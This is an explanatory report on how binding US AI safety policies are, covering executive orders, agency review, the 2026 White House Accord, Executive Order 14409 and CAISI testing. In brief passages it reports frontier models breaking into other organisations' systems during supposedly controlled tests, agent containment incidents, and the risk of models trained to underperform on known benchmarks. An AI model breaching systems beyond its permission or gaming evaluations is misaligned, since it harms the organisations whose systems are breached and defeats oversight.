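# The legal force of US executive-branch AI safety policies and the case for mandatory testing by statute

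## What makes a government AI safety policy legally binding

US federal policy on the safety of advanced AI rests mostly on company promises, executive orders and agency decisions, and Congress has put little of it into law. The policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Officials worry that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, and the usual remedy is to have someone examine the model before its public release. Developers often cooperate, but the kind of document that contains the policy largely determines whether the law requires them to.

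The examination is called pre-deployment testing. Testers give the model tasks that approximate the harm they fear, such as attacking a simulated company network, and count how often it succeeds. They also try to bypass the model's safeguards to see whether it will help with things its developer trained it to refuse. Developers do much of this testing themselves and bring in outside specialists for some of it. Government bodies also test models, chiefly the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

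Testing is mandatory only when a law requires it and backs the requirement with a penalty or a power to block the model. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model, and found that it could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The leading American developers also voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models.

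### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary commitment is the weakest form of AI safety policy. A company publicly promises, perhaps at the White House, to test its models or report incidents, though no statute requires it to do either. A company that breaks its commitment may damage its reputation and lose some customers, but the commitment itself carries no penalty.

A signed agreement between a developer and an agency can have more legal force, because a court can enforce it if it meets the ordinary tests of a contract. It may set out who gets access to which model, when, and what each side must keep secret. Many signed documents fail those tests because they only state intentions and leave each side free to walk away, so the signature adds little legal force. Even an enforceable contract binds only its parties, so a developer that never signed has no obligations under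 it.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It is powerful within the executive branch, where a president can use one to have the Commerce Department set up a testing programme or to change which AI products the departments buy. It binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

Agency action means the rules, orders, designations and directives that a federal department issues under power Congress has delegated to it. It can bind companies directly, and the statute behind it often sets fines or harsher penalties for violations. The agency must stay within the statute and follow the required procedure.

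A federal statute has more legal force than any other form of AI safety policy. Congress can impose a duty on every developer in the country, set the penalty for violating it, and keep it in force from one president to the next. Courts can refuse to apply the statute only if it conflicts with the Constitution.

This ranking is by legal force, and a policy with less legal force can have more practical effect. A company that depends on government contracts may care more about displeasing a cabinet secretary than about a small fine. The middle of the ranking is also approximate, because an executive order that rests on a clear grant of power from Congress can affect a company more than a cautious agency rule.

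### Why an executive order needs something behind it

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer, and they won within eight weeks of the order.

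Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and complained that the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, was too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize strike-bound plants, and had rejected the idea. Black thought that under the Constitution the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take over private mills at home, and that his duty to see the laws faithfully executed presupposes laws to execute. He thought Truman's order was in effect a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules and authorised an official to make more, and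 making laws is Congress's job "in both good and bad times".

The reasoning in the steel case also applies to software. A president can sign an order directing every developer to hand over its next model for testing, but a developer that refuses has broken no law unless a statute or a constitutional power supports the order.

Courts today usually start from a concurring opinion in the same case by Justice Robert Jackson, as Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains in a guide for Congress. Jackson thought that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories:

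1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. He expected events to settle such cases more than legal theory would.
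3. The action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its lowest, because a court must subtract from it whatever power Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set procedures for seizing industrial property and Truman had used none of them.

If Congress has neither granted nor refused a power to compel AI testing, an order that compels it would seem to fall in the twilight zone. The president would still need a power of his own, because silence from Congress does not create one, and Black's opinion leaves very little room for a presidential power to make rules for private business at home. Justice Tom Clark's opinion would be more useful to a government lawyer. Clark agreed that Truman had to lose, but only because Congress had prescribed other procedures. Where Congress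 has prescribed none, he wrote, the president's independent power depends on how grave the situation is. Clark wrote only for himself, though the three dissenters would have given the president even more power.

The president's safer course is to rely on a statute. In May 2026 Ball and Frazier considered three that might let the president compel vetting of frontier models: the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934. They doubted that any of them would suffice. Their review does not settle the matter, because it was a preliminary look in an opinion article and they favour voluntary testing, but it does show that the argument has to be about what existing statutes authorize.

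Executive orders are also easy to undo. A president can revoke his own orders or a predecessor's, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated to the president. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that required AI testing under the Defense Production Act. President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

### How courts check an agency

When a statute authorizes a president's policy, an agency usually carries it out, and agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it final, and anyone the rule injures can then challenge it in court. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds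 the agency's statutory authority or skips a required procedure. The court can also postpone the action during the case if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. A postponement could matter more than the final judgment to a developer whose product may be out of date in a few months.

Courts cannot review everything an agency does. Under the APA, the action generally has to be final. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* lists constitutional requirements as well, including standing (the challenger must have suffered or face a real injury) and ripeness (the dispute must be ready for decision). Voluntary testing tends to escape review because a company that agreed to it, and can stop, will struggle to identify either a final decision or an injury. Congress can also nullify an agency's rule by passing a joint resolution through both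 houses, if the president signs it.

The APA does not cover the president, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency". Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, describes the odd result. An agency that uses a power from Congress to bind the public must give notice, take comments and explain its decision, but a president who uses such a power need not. The gap is narrower in practice, because a challenger can sue the officials who carry out the president's order, much as the steel companies sued Sawyer, but it still gives presidents a reason to keep decisions in the White House. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, similarly complained that Executive Order 14409, President Trump's order on frontier models, relied on broad executive discretion to get around ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

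Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a statute as letting the executive branch make decisions of vast economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised them. The Supreme Court has refused on this ground to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of student debt, or a power to ensure safe working conditions as a power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed the earlier cases in his opinion and wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes.

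Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but relied on an ordinary reading of the statute, without the doctrine, and the remaining three dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". That may matter little to a developer challenging a testing order, because six justices, with or without the doctrine, declined to find an enormous power in the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute.

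The other doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. The Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, and the APA still requires them to defer to agencies on facts and policy. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

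An agency that relies on an old law about defence supplies for the power to test AI models has to persuade a judge that its reading of the law is the best one, not merely a plausible one. If Congress instead passed a new law that let CAISI decide which models need testing and how to test them, CAISI would have considerable discretion.

### Five questions to ask of any policy

The legal force of a policy depends on five things: whom it binds, what authority it rests on, what sanction follows if somebody disobeys, who can review it, and how it can end. The approval of new medicines in the United States illustrates all five in a system where the government has full power to demand testing before release.

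In 1937, no law required drug companies to test their products for safety. That year a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress amended the Act in 1962 to require companies to show that a new drug works as well.

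The Act binds anyone who wants to put a new drug on the interstate market, whether or not they ever promised anything. The statute itself requires the company to run trials and the FDA to judge the results. Selling an unapproved new drug is a crime even without intent to deceive, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence and up to three years for a repeat offence or a fraud. The government can also seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales. The FDA ordinarily has little need for these penalties, because a company cannot lawfully sell a new drug until it is approved, and the company bears the burden of any delay.

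A company whose drug the FDA rejects can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them and decides the legal questions for itself. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a particular drug, but only Congress can repeal the requirement that new drugs need approval. A president can appoint a lenient commissioner but cannot abolish the requirement by executive order. Even the emergency authorization through which the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public comes from a provision that Congress wrote into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

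## The White House Accord of 2026 and earlier voluntary promises

The most prominent federal AI safety agreement of 2026 has none of the legal mechanisms behind drug approval. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, Trump ordered agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the administration's new official name for artificial intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the corporate signers as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 30 people sat around the table with Trump, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, but no other executive signed.

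Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be controlled. In mid-September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for regulation requiring outside audits.

### What the six companies signed

The signers wrote that each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

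1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends (its "alignment"), during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
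3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal staff and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

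The Accord lacks almost everything that would make an audit trustworthy. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no test of an auditor's independence, no required qualifications or methods, and no duty to publish the results. It also leaves open what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report secret, and truthfully announce that it had passed an external audit.

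Even a rigorous audit of this kind would assess the company's controls rather than test its models before deployment. The Accord does not require anyone to test a particular model before release or to hold it back if it does badly, and it puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that it was unclear how the Commerce Department's own testing would fit in.

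Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The Accord invokes no statute or constitutional power, so his signature does not make it legally binding. It applies to six companies because they chose to sign it. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". No court or agency reviews the companies' compliance, and any of them can withdraw without a penalty.

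Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies at the Treasury, examines the Accord's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and he thinks any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could ever prove them false. He found the firmer "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. His reading is a little too harsh, because in the Accord's last sentence the signers declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Anyone trying to hold a signer to the Accord would start with that sentence, and would then have to establish what "this" requires.

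The promise to meet also creates an antitrust risk, because competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the developers allegedly coordinating to slow down. Martin thinks the companies could plausibly read Trump's signature as a hint that federal antitrust enforcers would not pursue them. Private plaintiffs could still sue, since they don't need the government's permission.

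### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. The Force coordinates federal policy and must give the president a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

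The report could matter more than the Accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. The Force can only recommend such a requirement, which a new or existing statute would have to authorize. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will also examine how the government could better respond with its existing powers.

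Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve as models. Both are odd models for a voluntary system, because statutes let them demand records and punish violations.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which it announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's contact point with the Force and the coordinator of its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force creates no new offences, so prosecutors must still rely on existing law.

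### The commitments of 2023

The Accord had a more detailed predecessor. In July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They also promised to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

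The older document is stronger on testing. Companies promised in it to let independent experts test models before release, and an outsider has some chance of finding out whether they did. The Accord has no equivalent promise, although its board committee and its audit of internal controls are new. It also has fewer signers, and Amazon and Microsoft are not among them.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the 2023 promises, using what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. A low score may reflect nondisclosure more than neglect, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. But the public cannot tell whether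 a company that disclosed nothing kept its promise, and the 2023 commitments gave nobody the power to check.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Developers also make promises independently of the White House. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes dangerous capabilities a future model might have and the safeguards the company intends to have ready by then. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and originally included an unusually demanding promise to pause development if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

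Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. However, the new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge when competition is close, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

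Anthropic did not need outside permission to make the change. If the pause requirement had been in a federal statute, the company would have had to persuade Congress to amend it, in public and against opposition. Seven months after the change, Amodei signed the Accord, which the company can also abandon without outside permission.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Mehta considers the FTC the main route to enforcing the Accord. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and he explains that a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving people. The FTC has used this theory for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which no law had required them to write.

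Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency must show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

If a signer told customers that an outside auditor had reviewed its controls when none had, the FTC would have a good case, because a hospital or bank choosing between AI models could well have relied on that false statement. If the company did hire an auditor but gave it two days and ignored its advice, the company would reply that the Accord sets no minimum for an audit and that its controls were "robust" in its own judgment. The FTC might still win if customers would reasonably have understood "independent audit" to mean something more, but it would have to argue over a term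 that the signers left undefined. Materiality would be harder to show for ordinary chatbot users, few of whom have heard of the Accord.

A policy change made openly is even harder to challenge legally. Anthropic published the new version of its policy when it removed its pause pledge, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly claim that the old version had misled them. But in 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. A customer who signed a long contract because of a safety pledge might make a similar complaint, but most customers can stop using the product.

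The penalty for a first violation is also mild. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop the deception, and can seek civil fines if the company then violates the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises, and the FTC made it final in 2012. Seven years later, in 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges of violating it. Members of the public cannot bring these cases themselves, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

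An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the Accord, that the agency is conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large developers, reports that the probe had been under way for weeks and concerns what OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed about a series of incidents and how they contained their AI agents. The agency reportedly plans to compel testimony from executives, issue civil investigative demands (similar to subpoenas), and question METR, a non-profit that had examined several of the incidents.

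The probe began before the Accord, so it cannot have started as an inquiry into a breach of it. It may not end in a deception case, because Section 5 also covers unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. If a developer's agents damaged other people's systems, the FTC could argue unfairness without pointing to any promise. Much will depend on Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. He may be willing to pursue the developers, since AI Central reports that he has described their safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. But he also serves an administration that has just endorsed self-policing.

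### Securities fraud

Investors have more legal options than customers do. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a shareholder can sue over a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. The shareholder must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that investors relied on it in buying or selling, and that the deception caused a loss. The SEC can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

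Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and Anthropic has been preparing to go public. The rule also covers private share sales, so it would still apply to a developer that stayed off the stock exchange.

Courts distinguish specific claims from corporate boasting, which they call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of a health insurer that had praised its own compliance efforts shortly before regulators found serious violations. The court reasoned that no reasonable investor would rely on such generic statements. The phrase "robust internal controls" closely resembles the language in that case. The word "believe" gives the signers further protection, because under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead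 if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it, for instance if executives said they believed in controls that their own engineers had reported as broken.

Securities law can penalise a company for specific safety claims that mislead investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX while knowing that a flight-control system posed a safety issue. A comparable AI case would need a developer that reassured investors about a particular model while hiding a known problem with it. Disclosing risks helps a developer defend itself. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told. Securities law also compensates investors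 for their losses, so a developer that disclosed a danger to them and then released the model anyway might not violate it.

### Contract law

The Accord lacks most of what a court would look for in a contract, though it has a title and seven signatures. An enforceable contract normally requires each side to give something for the other's promise, an intention to be legally bound, and terms definite enough for a judge to identify a breach. The government promised the companies nothing in the Accord. Trump's description of it as "morally binding" would help a company argue that nobody intended to be legally bound.

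Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. A business that spent heavily to integrate a model because its developer had promised annual outside audits might have such a claim. Its claim would be stronger if it had written the audits into its purchase contract. Large customers are free to do this, and it may be the most practical way to make part of the Accord binding. Someone harmed by the model who was not a customer would have no such contract to sue on.

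The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, where Martin was formerly deputy director, can require companies to accept binding safeguards when a foreign investment threatens national security. The law requires its agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a company that violates one faces a penalty. The committee can insist on those terms because Congress gave it power over the transaction, but the White House had no comparable power over the six companies on 29 September.

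### Why governments still ask for promises

Companies can make voluntary promises faster than Congress can pass laws. Amodei published his essay in mid-September and signed the Accord by the end of the month, while legislation often takes years. Voluntary promises can also draw on knowledge that regulators lack, because the people who understand how a new model fails mostly work for its developer. National Law Review makes a good case that rules prescribing exact safeguards would soon be obsolete, and that a general duty to have working controls and allow independent testing of them would last longer. A voluntary trial could show legislators which kinds of audit are worth requiring.

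Companies have their own reasons to comply. Mehta thinks the biggest is that they want people to use their products while polls show widespread distrust of AI, and he adds that many employees sincerely worry about the risks. In the week of the Accord, OpenAI announced, without a legal order, that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while demands for regulation are growing, but he also asked who would punish them if they did.

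Martin argues that companies will slow down only if safety failures cost them more than falling behind does, and the Accord changes neither cost. He cites Anthropic's leaked filing, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue that had grown more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. A company in that position needs to keep selling better models, and spending on containing them competes with spending on improving them.

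AI Central objects for a different reason. It argues that the Accord costs the large developers almost nothing because they already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, and that smaller competitors would bear most of the new expense if Congress later turned the same four layers into law. The newsletter also notes that the Accord's commitments fall short of what the signers had publicly demanded only weeks before. The effect on smaller competitors would depend on how Congress wrote the law, since a statute could exempt small developers, but the point about the Accord's low cost to large developers fits the evidence. Amodei himself called the Accord only "a start".

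The indirect routes to enforcement also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A developer that commits to 60 days of outside testing before every release gives the FTC and shareholders a clear standard to hold it to, while a promise of "robust" controls gives them very little to enforce. Any competent company lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording. If a statute required the 60 days, the developer would have to do the testing whatever it had promised.

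## Executive Order 14409 and government testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, almost four months before the Accord. The order lets the government examine frontier models before release if their developers choose to take part. It responds to the kind of danger raised by Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced in April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of software vulnerabilities and can also work out how to exploit them.

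### The text of the order

The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), runs to three pages, and much of it concerns the government's own computers. Section 2 contains ordinary instructions from a president to his subordinates. It directs federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and willing companies can find and patch software vulnerabilities together.

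Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a testing system. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and CISA defends civilian networks.

Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so officials can choose how much a company learns about why its model qualified. The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre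 at hacking.

Section 3(b) calls for the agencies and developers to design a voluntary framework together. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early. A bank or an electricity company could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have a model as capable. Heath points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access lasts.

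Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration relies on this disclaimer when it calls the system voluntary, but the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority other laws already give each department, so the order does not prevent the Commerce Department from restricting a model if an existing statute allows it. Ten days after the signing, the department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

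The order cites no specific statute as its basis, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". That is enough for a voluntary programme, but Heath expects courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. Under Section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't sue under it if an agency keeps a model for 45 days or leaks its secrets. The developer would have to rely on another law or a signed agreement.

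### What the 30 days run from

The government's 30 days under the order run up to the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which is earlier than public release. The word "other" also suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. The law firm Taft reads the period the same way in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. However, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a programme for sharing models before their public release, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, wrote of access "before deployment". Heath thinks the references to public release are a mistake.

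The difference could be months. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to 40 banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the text, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government's access could start as late as 1 November, a month after the banks and utilities got the model.

Heath worries that a model might never be released beyond trusted partners, since the order sets no deadline for wider release. He acknowledges that this depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer that stops waiting and releases its model to the public does not violate the order.

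The main change from an earlier draft was the length of the period for government access before release. The draft had asked for up to 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days, and that the final version includes the commerce secretary among the officials to be consulted. According to BGR, Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns. The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

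The dispute over whether the framework should say 14 days or 90 suggests that developers expected to comply with it. A company that felt free to ignore the framework would have had little reason to care about the number, but 90 days is a long time for a company that plans to comply and releases a new model every few months.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

Government testing of frontier models predates the order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety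 Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the risks.

The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, bringing the total to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names the three as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

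The 2026 agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers may also provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. If testers see only the refusals, they learn how well the safeguards work at the time of the test. Turning the safeguards off lets them find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do after getting around the safeguards.

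A developer can probably leave a testing agreement whenever it likes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, so a developer that stopped sharing its models would not breach a contract. The 2026 agreements are unlikely to be much stricter in practice, because CAISI has no statutory power to demand a model or to fine a developer that withholds one.

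CAISI had the agreements and the experience, but the order gave the decision on covered models to the NSA and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following Trump's order on official vocabulary. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader, since one director had lasted days and the next a few months, and that it was still not publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

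Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, but without published reports, outsiders would have trouble telling whether anyone had softened the findings.

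### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House announced no agreements with companies afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

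The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. That is correct, since the order does not require publication. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

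The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer or a foreign government that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests might give hackers ideas. It is much harder to see why the confidentiality rules or the method of choosing trusted partners should be secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. A small developer can't prepare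 for a test if it doesn't know what the test involves, or even whether its next model would need one.

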